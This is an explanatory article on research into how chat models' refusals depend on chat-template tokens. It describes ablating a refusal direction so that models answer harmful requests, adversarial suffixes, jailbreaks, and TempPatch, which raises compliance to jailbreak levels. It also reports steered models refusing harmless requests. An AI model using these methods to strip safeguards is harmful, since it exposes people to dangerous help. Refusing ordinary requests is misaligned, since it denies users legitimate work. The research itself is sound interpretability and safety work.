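# Refusal and the chat-template tokens before a language model's reply

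## What are post-instruction template tokens?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. It generates text one token at a time, using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained further to answer users' messages and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. It still works by continuing text, so the prompt has to mark where the user's message ends and where the reply should start. The chat template, a fixed format of special tokens, marks these points and shows who is speaking. Chat software adds the template around every message, and most users never see it.

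Post-instruction tokens are the part of the chat template between the user's message and the model's reply. Many models have about five of them, and they are the same whatever the user asks. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that refusal in chat models depends too heavily on these few tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models refuse harmful requests less often when the tokens are missing.

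### One request in two formats

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama 3 uses the question "What is France's capital?" as an example. The template puts five tokens before the question: a beginning-of-text marker, a marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header, and a double newline. The five post-instruction tokens come right after the question mark. The table lists them beside the ones that Gemma, Google's family of open models, uses for the same question.

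| Place after the message | Counted from the end | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker |
| 2 | −4 | header-opening marker | newline |
| 3 | −3 | the word "assistant" | start-of-turn marker |
| 4 | −2 | header-closing marker | the word "model" |
| 5 | −1 | double newline | newline |

The tokens differ between models, but they appear in the same place and serve the same purpose. Llama 2 has no header and uses only a short closing tag. In Llama 3, Meta counts the newlines as part of the format, and the prompt has to end with the assistant header for the model to start its reply.

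Since messages vary in length, researchers often count positions from the end, so that −1 is always the last template token. Zhao and colleagues also name the two most important positions. t_inst is the last token of the user's message, here the question mark, and t_post-inst is the last template token, here the double newline.

### What information reaches these tokens

Llama, Gemma and most other current chat models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to it:

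new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes it as a shared channel that all the model's components read from and write to. Its value at one token and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. In the France example, the vector at the question mark after layer 12 is one activation. It contains whatever the model has computed about the text up to that point, but it is hard to interpret because a single number in the vector rarely stands for a single idea.

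The MLP in the formula is a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight. The head then sums the values according to these weights and adds the result to the residual stream of the token with the query. A token's value state is therefore the information that a head can copy from it. At the word "assistant", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "capital" and copy that token's value state. The weights show where a head copies from, but not whether the copied information affects the answer. Barez and colleagues cite work in which attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

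These models use causal attention, in which a mask sets the weight on every later token to zero. The "user" header before the France question therefore has the same activations whatever the question is. Leong and colleagues leave that part of the template out of their analysis for this reason. The tokens after the question can draw on the whole question.

Zhao and colleagues stress that both t_inst, here the question mark, and t_post-inst have access to the entire instruction. The difference is that t_post-inst also has access to the template tokens in between. At the question mark, nothing yet shows that the message is over, since the user could have gone on to a second sentence. The end-of-turn marker is the first token that shows the message has ended.

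The model uses its final-layer vector at the last template token to compute the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and in many models that first token is enough to identify a refusal. Llama 3 mostly refuses with "I cannot" or "I can't". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this on answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which began most often with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

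If a model's refusals are recognizable from the first word, some decision about refusing must be readable at the last template token, because the model predicts the first word from that position. This would be true even with flawless safety training or a different template. With no template, the decision would be readable at the last token of the message instead. Finding a strong refusal signal at t_post-inst is therefore unsurprising.

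It is still an open question whether refusal relies on the post-instruction tokens more than this fact requires. The model may work out that a request is harmful at the positions of the user's own words, with the double newline only collecting the result in time for the first word of the reply. The other four template tokens could then be nearly irrelevant. Alternatively, the template tokens may gather information from the request in the middle layers, and the judgment may form there. Disturbing a few fixed tokens could then flip the judgment without changing any word of the request. Leong and colleagues call their version of this second possibility template-anchored safety alignment.

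### Reading a signal and testing whether the model uses it

Suppose a researcher records the activation at the double newline for many user messages in French and many in English, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two languages apart. Probes are usually linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and compare it with a threshold. If the probe sorts new messages correctly, information about the language is present at that token in a form that is easy to extract.

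The probe does not show that the model uses that information to choose the language of its reply. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be present but unused by any later layer, or that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property. A very flexible probe can even fit noise. They recommend training the same probe on random labels as a baseline, to see how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the property is absent, since the property may be encoded in a form too complicated for that probe to find.

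In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the weights of a probe that reads truth from Gemma-2-9B were a poor guide to what drove the model's answers. They applied the probe at the final token of the templated prompt, with the model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how much the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. The contrast was weaker when they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the rest. Removing shared features then flipped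 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had some effect.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens covering the objects, but changing those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, changing the same tokens flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little from them.

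A difference-in-means direction is simpler than a trained probe. The researcher averages the activations over the French messages, averages them over the English ones, and subtracts:

r = mean(French) − mean(English)

The result reflects every average difference between the two sets. If the French messages were mostly about cooking, r would be partly a cooking direction. This matters for refusal because models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so subtracting one set's average from the other's cannot by itself distinguish a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal.

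Testing whether a direction matters requires an intervention. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing x with x + αr, where α sets the strength. If the model now answers an English question about France in French, the direction can cause French replies. Barez and colleagues take this as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, since the added vector may work through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. A direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

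Ablation does the opposite. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length one, it removes that component from an activation:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If French messages no longer get French replies after a component is removed, the model needed that component. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using it, because another part of the network can carry the same information. Removing the component can also remove unrelated information.

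In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) derived their refusal direction from activations at the post-instruction tokens, but ablated it at every token and in every layer. Such an experiment can show that the direction affects refusal, but not that it does so specifically at the template tokens.

Activation patching is better suited to finding where in the prompt an effect comes from. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and measure what changes. Leong and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "How to make a bomb" and "How to read a book". The effect of a patch is the change in the probability that the model complies with the bomb request. Researchers can patch only the template tokens or only the user's words, then compare the effects. They can also patch only the value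 states, which changes what an attention head copies from a token without changing the head's attention weights.

In the final layer, the activation at the last template token completely determines the first word of the reply. Patching it therefore changes that word in any model, however the model handles safety. The informative patches are in earlier layers, at the other template tokens, or in the value states. Even a large effect doesn't establish what role a token plays. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* notes that patching can identify a token that influences the outcome without showing whether it holds reliable information about the task or only passes along an intermediate signal.

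### How researchers score a refusal

All of these experiments require a way to tell a refusal from an answer, and the easiest is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if any of them appears anywhere in it. Zhao and colleagues also match phrases. The method is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it would count a letter of apology that the user asked for as a refusal.

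A fixed list of refusal phrases also misses refusals in unfamiliar words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 refusals without reasons from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Llama-3.1-8B had its own stock sentence. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, so a fixed list probably works better on the older open models used in much of this research than on current ones.

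The main alternative to phrase matching is a judge, a second model that reads the reply and classifies it. Arditi and colleagues add Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels replies safe or unsafe, and show cases where the two scores disagree. One model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. That reply has no refusal phrase and no harmful content. Another model, asked for a bomb tutorial, gave a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. The judge labeled it safe, although the model had complied as best it could. Conversely, a Qwen model began with "I cannot" and then outlined what it had declined to give. Phrase matching counts that reply as a refusal, while the judge labels it unsafe.

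This kind of judge measures harm, so it can give an incompetent answer the same label as a refusal. It also can't identify refusals of harmless requests, because it labels a response "safe" whether the model describes the benefits of yoga or declines to. Studies of excessive refusal therefore have to search for refusal phrases or use a judge with different instructions.

Some experiments measure refusal in a single pass through the model, without generating a reply. Arditi and colleagues add up the probability P that the model gives to typical first tokens of a refusal, which for Llama 3 means just "I", and convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). But "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to", and a refusal in the first sentence may not last, as in the Qwen reply. The score also comes from the last template token, so any disturbance there affects it directly, whether or not the rest of the reply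 would have changed. Arditi and colleagues use the score to filter prompts and choose among candidate directions, but they evaluate their main results on full replies of up to 512 tokens.

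## What does the refusal direction at these tokens show?

Much of the later work on refusal at the template tokens builds on the direction that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found a single vector that controls refusal. Removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that a simple internal signal drives refusal, but much weaker evidence that the signal belongs to the template tokens, because Arditi and colleagues looked for the vector only at those tokens.

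### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues used only 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as writing a speech. They ran each model on both sets and computed the difference in means, r, at every post-instruction token and every layer. Llama 3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate directions.

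To choose one, they tested every candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and measured the log-odds that the reply would open with a typical refusal token. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered this score most on harmful prompts, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction on harmless prompts had to bring the average score above zero, the point where a refusal becomes more likely than not. Removing it had to leave the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since a direction from the last layers might work just by blocking words like "I".

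Both interventions apply at every token, but addition adds r only in the layer the direction came from, while ablation removes the component along r̂ in every layer.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations at the chosen token and layer average (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to the harmless average gives (5, 5), the harmful average.

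For ablation, the harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r̂, so it moves to

(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The harmless average has a component of 2 and moves to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). Ablation has removed the average difference between the two sets, but other differences remain. For example, a harmful prompt at (9, 2) also has a component of 7 and moves to (4.8, −3.6), so it is as far from the harmful average as before.

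Subtracting r would also move the harmful average onto the harmless one, but it would push the harmless average to (−1, −3), away from where activations normally lie. Arditi and colleagues saw the effect of this in Llama 3 8B. Subtraction and ablation both cut refusal of harmful requests to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error on its own ordinary replies from 0.195 to 0.441, and ablation only to 0.213.

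### What adding and removing it does

The main test of ablation used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Llama 3 8B refused 95% of them normally and 1% after ablation. The Llama Guard 2 judge labeled 97% of its replies safe before ablation and 15% after. Refusal also fell in the other models.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list present continuous verbs, saying that this would be "illegal and unethical".

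Ablation did little other damage. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models lost less than 1% on average. But all 13 models dropped 1.0 to 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The ablated Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for that sentence, so ablation had not simply made the model unable to produce those words.

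Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results for Llama 2 fit that conclusion less well. They tested models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation. With the direction removed and no system prompt, the 70B model complied with 62.9% of requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Adding Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, reduced that to 4.4%. Qwen 7B, with its refusal direction removed, complied with 75% to 79% with or without a system prompt, and giving it Llama 2's system prompt made little difference. So in Llama 2, something besides this direction can make the model refuse, at least when the prompt asks for caution.

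### Where the direction comes from

The table shows the position and layer that the selection procedure chose in each model. Layer numbers start from zero.

| Position | Models, with chosen layer and total layers |
|---|---|
| −1 | Qwen 1.8B (15 of 24), 7B (17 of 32), 14B (23 of 40), 72B (62 of 80); Yi 34B (37 of 60); Gemma 7B (14 of 28); Llama 2 7B (14 of 32), 13B (26 of 40), 70B (21 of 80) |
| −2 | Gemma 2B (10 of 18) |
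| −5 | Yi 6B (20 of 32); Llama 3 8B (12 of 32), 70B (25 of 80) |

In nine of the 13 models, the best vector came from the last template token. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the end-of-turn marker, four tokens earlier. In Llama 3 8B, a usable difference between harmful and harmless requests is already present at that marker by layer 12.

The table doesn't show where refusal happens. The search didn't test vectors from the user's own tokens, so it couldn't reveal whether a vector from t_inst, the last token of the message, might have worked as well or better. The interventions also acted on every token, so a vector taken from the end-of-turn marker in Llama 3 may have its effect at the double newline or at the user's words.

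The chosen position also depends on the scoring rule. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) searched the last five token positions in eight models with a method that doesn't use the model's output. They add each candidate direction to harmless prompts and ablate it from harmful ones, then check whether the activations now resemble those of the opposite set. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They compute it in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most.

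The resulting directions generally steered refusal about as well as those from the original procedure, but they often came from different tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the original procedure picked position −5 and COSMIC picked −1, one layer apart. In Gemma 7B, the original procedure picked −1 and COSMIC picked −4, both at layer 14. Several template tokens therefore seem to hold vectors that work about equally well, so the selected position is weak evidence of which token matters most.

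Some choices of token position recur across papers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that positions −5 and −1 gave the most effective directions in Llama 3.1 8B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also reads the direction at −5 in that model, and at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B. But these are again choices among template tokens.

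In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues report a test for the refusal direction outside the template. They took four chat models and their base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. They replaced the post-instruction template with a newline and measured how closely the activation there matched the refusal direction. The match was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, in both base and chat models. They infer that safety training puts an existing representation to a new use. The result also means that the direction can appear without the template tokens. It doesn't show that the models use it there, since base models don't refuse.

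Arditi and colleagues also examined adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker optimizes and appends to a request so that the model complies. They tested one suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The activations at the last token closely matched the refusal direction both without a suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, the match fell to about the level seen for harmless requests.

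They traced the drop to attention. The eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the user's instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead. In this small model, the last template token seems to get at least part of its refusal signal directly from the user's words rather than through the other template tokens. The analysis covers only one model and one suffix, and because it looks only at the last token, it can't show whether the signal survived at other positions.

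### What the direction represents

Comparing harmful and harmless prompts can't separate harmfulness from refusal, so Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their vector might stand for "harm" or "danger". They use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead sorts prompts by the model's behaviour. It takes prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and subtracts the average over those the model answered from the average over those it refused. This contrast is closer to refusal itself, though the refused prompts probably still tend to be more harmful.

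Siu and colleagues tried nearly the reverse by instructing models to refuse everything. They extracted and selected a direction under that instruction, then tested it without the instruction. The instructed models refused harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so their behaviour no longer differed between the two sets. The resulting direction worked better than the usual one in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablating it led the model to comply with 84% of harmful requests, compared with 62% for the usual direction. The method largely failed in Qwen2.5 72B, where compliance after ablation was 17%, about 70 points lower than with the usual direction.

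Siu and colleagues take the successes as evidence that a refusal signal persists inside the model even when its outputs show no contrast. A harmfulness signal would explain the Llama result just as well. Zhao and colleagues separate the two with a second direction, for harmfulness, which they read at the last token of the user's message.

### One direction or several?

The best evidence for a single shared direction comes from translated prompts. Wang and colleagues translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Thai and Yoruba, and extracted directions from several of them. Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. In the three models tested, ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction also brought compliance close to or above 90% in all the languages where the model normally refuses.

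Yoruba was the exception because the models rarely refused harmful requests in it to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but only 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the directions are nearly parallel across languages. However, harmful and harmless prompts lie farther apart in some languages than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a standard score for the separation of two groups was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. A model can therefore have the right direction and still refuse unreliably, because many harmful prompts don't lie far enough along it. Wang and colleagues read the directions at the post-instruction tokens, which are the same in every language. This comparison doesn't show whether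 the directions would be as parallel at the user's own words, which differ between languages.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used a different search method, gradient-based optimization, and found that refusal depends on "concept cones" rather than a single direction. A concept cone consists of all the vectors made by adding a few basic directions with non-negative weights. It contains infinitely many directions, and each of them can control refusal.

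This contradicts a strong reading of Arditi and colleagues, that refusal is one vector, but not their experiments, which show that at least one vector has a large effect. They call their work an existence proof. The difference in means might be one of many vectors in such a cone.

A second argument is that models refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, for lack of an ability, and because the request is too vague. The directions differ, but those for safety and content policy resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

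However, steering with any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study explains this using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. It found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, along with features specific to each kind that shape how the model words the refusal. This would account for both sets of findings, since a single vector can switch refusal on by driving the common core, while ablating one vector leaves other refusal components in place.

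A third complication is that setting the component along r̂ to zero, as ablation does, isn't neutral. In the two-number example, the average harmless prompt had a component of 2. Affine concept editing instead removes the component and then adds back the harmless average for that component, which would take the harmful average from (5, 5) to (2, 1). Siu and colleagues found that the better formula depends on the model. Gemma 2 9B complied with about 47% of harmful requests under plain ablation and 78% under the affine edit, while Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B responded strongly to plain ablation.

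Even then, some models don't behave as if refusal lay along a single line. In Gemma 2 27B, the original selection procedure found no direction that met its conditions, and ablating the one that COSMIC picked had practically no effect. Siu and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in five models that had lost most of it, by adding a direction at increasing strength. The models became safer at the lowest strength, but at two or three times that strength, Gemma 2 9B complied with more harmful requests than it had before the intervention. That shouldn't happen if refusal increases steadily along the direction. They suggest that either refusal has a more complicated shape in these models or the difference in means misses part of it.

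This dispute matters for the template tokens because an experiment that measures only one vector can miss refusal signals along others. A weak reading at the user's words would therefore not prove that no relevant signal is there.

### Changing only the last two tokens

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) changed activations only at the last two tokens of the prompt, which they call the generation boundary, or TBG. They made the change once, while the model processed the prompt, and did not intervene while it generated its reply.

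In Llama 3.2 3B, the two tokens are the header-closing marker and the double newline. In the five Qwen3.5 models, the template inserts an empty reasoning block when reasoning is off, and the two tokens are the block's closing tag and the blank line after it. TBG therefore covers only the end of the post-instruction tokens and excludes the end-of-turn marker, which is the source of the direction in Llama 3.

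Their direction was also computed differently. They appended either a harm-related word or a neutral word of similar length to each of 96 prompts, using 24 word pairs such as "bomb" and "garden". They then subtracted the neutral version's activation from the harmful version's, which cancels out the prompt, and averaged over all prompts and pairs to find the shift that harm words have in common. The result measures how alarming words shift activations at the boundary, which is narrower than the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

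They then tested the direction on 136 cases they had not used to build it. Appending a harm word to a prompt made the models refuse more often, even when the word had nothing to do with the request. Subtracting 1.5 times the average shift undid between 41% (Llama) and 92% (the smallest Qwen model and Phi-4-mini) of that increase. Adding the same amount to the original prompts, without any harm word, caused refusals. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

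| Model | Refusal removed by subtracting | Refusal created by adding | Removal beyond a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25 | 28 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9 | 10 | 7 |

The last column reports the stricter of two controls. In the weaker control, random directions of the same length as the refusal direction moved refusal by at most 2 points. For the stricter one, Zhang and colleagues scaled up a random direction until it disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts as much as the refusal direction did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the length. The refusal direction still removed more refusal in every model, although in the two largest Qwen models the random direction removed roughly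 half as much.

In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all of the effect came from the final token. In a separate test with a smaller dose, changing only that token moved refusal by 7.0 points, compared with 1.1 for changing only the token before it. At the harm word in the user's message, most of the activation difference was specific to that word, and it barely predicted whether refusal would rise (a rank correlation of about 0.2). At the template boundary, the shift common to all harm words was much larger, and the correlation was 0.65. This is better evidence of concentration than the original search gave because it compares a template position with a position in the message, but it is only a correlation and comes from one model.

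The intervention also has a weakness, which is that Zhang and colleagues applied it late, at a layer about 88% of the way through each model. Arditi and colleagues set a limit of 80% to exclude directions that merely block the opening words of a refusal. Beyond that depth, the computation at the last token mostly serves to predict the first word of the reply. The random controls rule out a general disturbance, but not a direction that simply makes refusal words more likely. The results partly address this concern, because Zhang and colleagues judged full replies. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share of replies with substantive help changed as expected, by 7 to 8 percentage points, about as much as the share of refusals.

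The effects are also small next to those of full ablation. At the largest dose Zhang and colleagues tried in Qwen3.5-4B, refusal of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous fell by 21.5 points from 88.6%. Refusal of toxic prompts fell by only 4.1 points from 98.6%, whereas ablation at every token and layer had cut refusal in Llama 3 8B from 95% to 1%. The two experiments differ in the model, the direction and the layer as well as in the number of tokens, so the gap doesn't measure how much refusal depends on the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test adding their direction at the user's words. Their experiment shows that changing the activations at the last tokens can change whether the model refuses in borderline cases, but comparing the influence of those tokens with that of the request requires altering each separately, as activation patching does.

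## Does refusal depend more on the template tokens than on the user's words?

Leong and colleagues made the most direct comparison in a paper at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They changed what a model reads at the user's words and at the post-instruction template tokens, one region at a time. In the models they tested, the template tokens clearly mattered far more for refusal. Their conclusion that safety relies too heavily on the template goes further than the experiment does, because the template tokens already carry information from the request.

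They used six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones from a version of Alpaca without the requests that tend to trigger refusals. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with exactly the same number of tokens. Model families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers built a separate set of pairs for each model. Without this matching, a longer message could draw more attention just by having more tokens, and the two prompts wouldn't line up position by position for patching.

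### Attention moves toward the template

The attention measurement looks at where heads copy from at the last template token. For each head, Leong and colleagues added up the attention weights that fall on the user's words, and did the same for the template region. They averaged the sums over each set of requests and subtracted:

shift = average weight on harmful requests − average weight on harmless requests

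If a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the template after harmful requests and 0.10 after harmless ones, its shift toward the template is 0.20. In all six models, the shifts toward the template had a longer positive tail, meaning that some heads put much more weight there when the request was harmful. The shifts for the user's words had a longer negative tail.

Leong and colleagues, for example, compare the attention of one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B on two ten-token requests, one to describe types of green tea and the other about getting past plagiarism-detection software. At the double newline, the head focuses on the noun "tea" for the harmless request and on the word "assistant" in the template for the harmful one.

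The averages over all heads are less uniform. An appendix gives them for two of the models:

| Model | All tokens before the message | Of which the very first token | User's words | Template region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.005 | +0.0003 | −0.050 | +0.045 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.153 | +0.150 | −0.178 | +0.025 |

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so any weight the user's words lose must go to other tokens. In Llama 3 8B, nine tenths of it goes to the template. In Llama 2 7B, most of it goes to the first token of the prompt, which comes before the request and so contains no information about it. Leong and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, a known pattern in which a head with nothing useful to copy puts its weight on the first token. They treat the Llama 2 result as a supplement to their hypothesis, but it is weak support at best, because a head can stop copying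 from the request without starting to rely on the template.

The measurement has other weaknesses. The template region includes the last template token, so a head that puts more weight on its own position also counts as shifting toward the template. The pairs match in length but not in topic or punctuation. In the green tea example, the harmless message ends with a full stop and the harmful one doesn't. If the two sets differ that way throughout, part of the shift could come from the full stops.

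Attention weights are also a poor measure of what a head contributes to the output. The eight heads that Arditi and colleagues traced in Qwen 1.8B normally attend to the user's instruction, so a histogram of all heads may not represent the ones that matter for refusal.

### Swapping one region at a time

The patching experiment tests the same idea by intervention. Leong and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly the model tends to comply without generating a full reply for every patch. They took final-layer activations at the last template token and subtracted the mean for harmful requests from the mean for harmless ones. An activation's dot product with the resulting direction is its compliance score, m. A high score means the activation resembles those that follow harmless requests.

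This score distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7% in cross-validation, where researchers test a probe on requests they held out when building it. The labels are based on the type of request, not on how the model responded. Since these models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, the score probably tracks compliance well, but it doesn't measure compliance directly.

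The patch changes value states, the information that an attention head can copy from each token. The model processes a harmful request as usual up to the last template token. When it processes that last token, the researchers replace the value states in only one region with those from the paired harmless request. They don't patch the last token's own value states, because that would affect the score too directly.

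Not every head matters for refusal, so they first patched both regions together, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much the score changed. Then they patched each region separately, adding heads one by one from the most important down.

To compare models, they express the result as a normalized indirect effect, the share of the gap between harmful and harmless that a patch closes:

effect = (m after patching − m for the harmful request) / (m for the harmless request − m for the harmful request)

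Suppose the harmful request scores 2 and the harmless one scores 10. If patching the template tokens raises the harmful request's score to 7, the effect is (7 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.625. If patching the user's words raises it only to 3, the effect is 0.125. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means the score reached the harmless level.

The formula in the February 2025 version of the paper is slightly different. Leong and colleagues subtract the harmless score in the numerator and divide by the harmful score minus the harmless one. With the numbers above, the template patch would give (7 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.375, and no patch would give 1. The result is one minus the share of the gap closed, so if the formula were read literally, a larger value would mean a weaker patch and the finding would be reversed. The error seems to be only in the notation, because their curves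 start at 0 and rise with the number of patched heads. This fits the corrected formula and the paper's general definition of an indirect effect.

Patching the template tokens in a few heads closed much of the gap. Patching the user's words in the same heads did little, and in most of the models the difference remained large even after many more heads were patched. The template region had the larger effect even though it is very short. In Llama 3, it has only four tokens, not counting the last one.

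### What the user's words had already contributed

The table lists the information that the last template token can draw on under each patch.

| Patch | At the user's words | At the earlier template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | From the harmful request | From the harmful request |
| User's words only | From the harmless request | From the harmful request |
| Template tokens only | From the harmful request | From the harmless request |
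| Both | From the harmless request | From the harmless request |

When the researchers patch only the user's words, the end-of-turn marker and the word "assistant" already carry information from the original harmful request. The patch therefore cuts the direct route from the user's words to the last token but leaves the indirect route, through the other template tokens, intact.

A weak effect from that patch therefore doesn't show that the user's words are unimportant. If researchers replaced the words and let the model recompute everything after them, the model would receive the harmless request and answer it. Because the template tokens are the same in every prompt, any difference at those positions between a bomb request and a book request comes from the user's words.

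The experiment shows that in these six models, the last token draws mostly on the other template tokens. If it drew mainly on the user's words, patching the template would have changed little. The information that leads to refusal has collected in the template tokens before the model chooses its first word, and a change at those few positions is enough to disrupt it.

Leong and colleagues call this reliance excessive and describe it as a shortcut. To show that, they would need to know how much the model relies on the template tokens for other properties of its reply. The patching experiment doesn't test this, but researchers could run the same swap on pairs of harmless requests that call for replies in different languages, or for a poem and a table. If the template tokens dominated there too, refusal would just be one more property of the reply that the model determines at these positions.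 The attention measurement does compare harmful with harmless requests, and it gives some evidence that harmful requests involve the template more than usual, but it has the problems described above.

The form this information takes is also unclear. The template tokens might hold a finished judgment that the request is harmful, a decision to refuse, or a general summary of the request from which later layers compute both. Any of these would make the template patch effective.

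### Replacing template states throughout the reply

A compliance score at one position might change without changing the reply. Leong and colleagues therefore ran a second intervention, TempPatch, on full replies of up to 512 tokens. As the model generated each token of its answer to a harmful request, they replaced the value states at the template positions with those from a harmless request, this time including the last template token. They left the value states at the user's words unchanged.

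They patched only a fraction of the heads, in the same order of importance as before. For each model they tried fractions from 10% to 90% on the JailbreakBench requests and kept the best one. Then they used a detector to measure compliance on HarmBench, a separate set.

Changing the template states with TempPatch raised compliance to levels comparable with three known jailbreaks, and sometimes higher. Jailbreaks are attacks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One of the three is a fixed role-play prompt, another uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and the third uses a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The contrast was largest in the two Llama 3 models, where the attacks had limited success and TempPatch did notably better. In Llama 3 8B, the role-play prompt never worked, the suffixes worked on 29.6% of requests, and the rewriting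 attack worked on 56.6%.

This is good causal evidence because refusal failed even though the model had access to the full harmful request at every step. The evidence also covers whole replies, unlike the compliance score.

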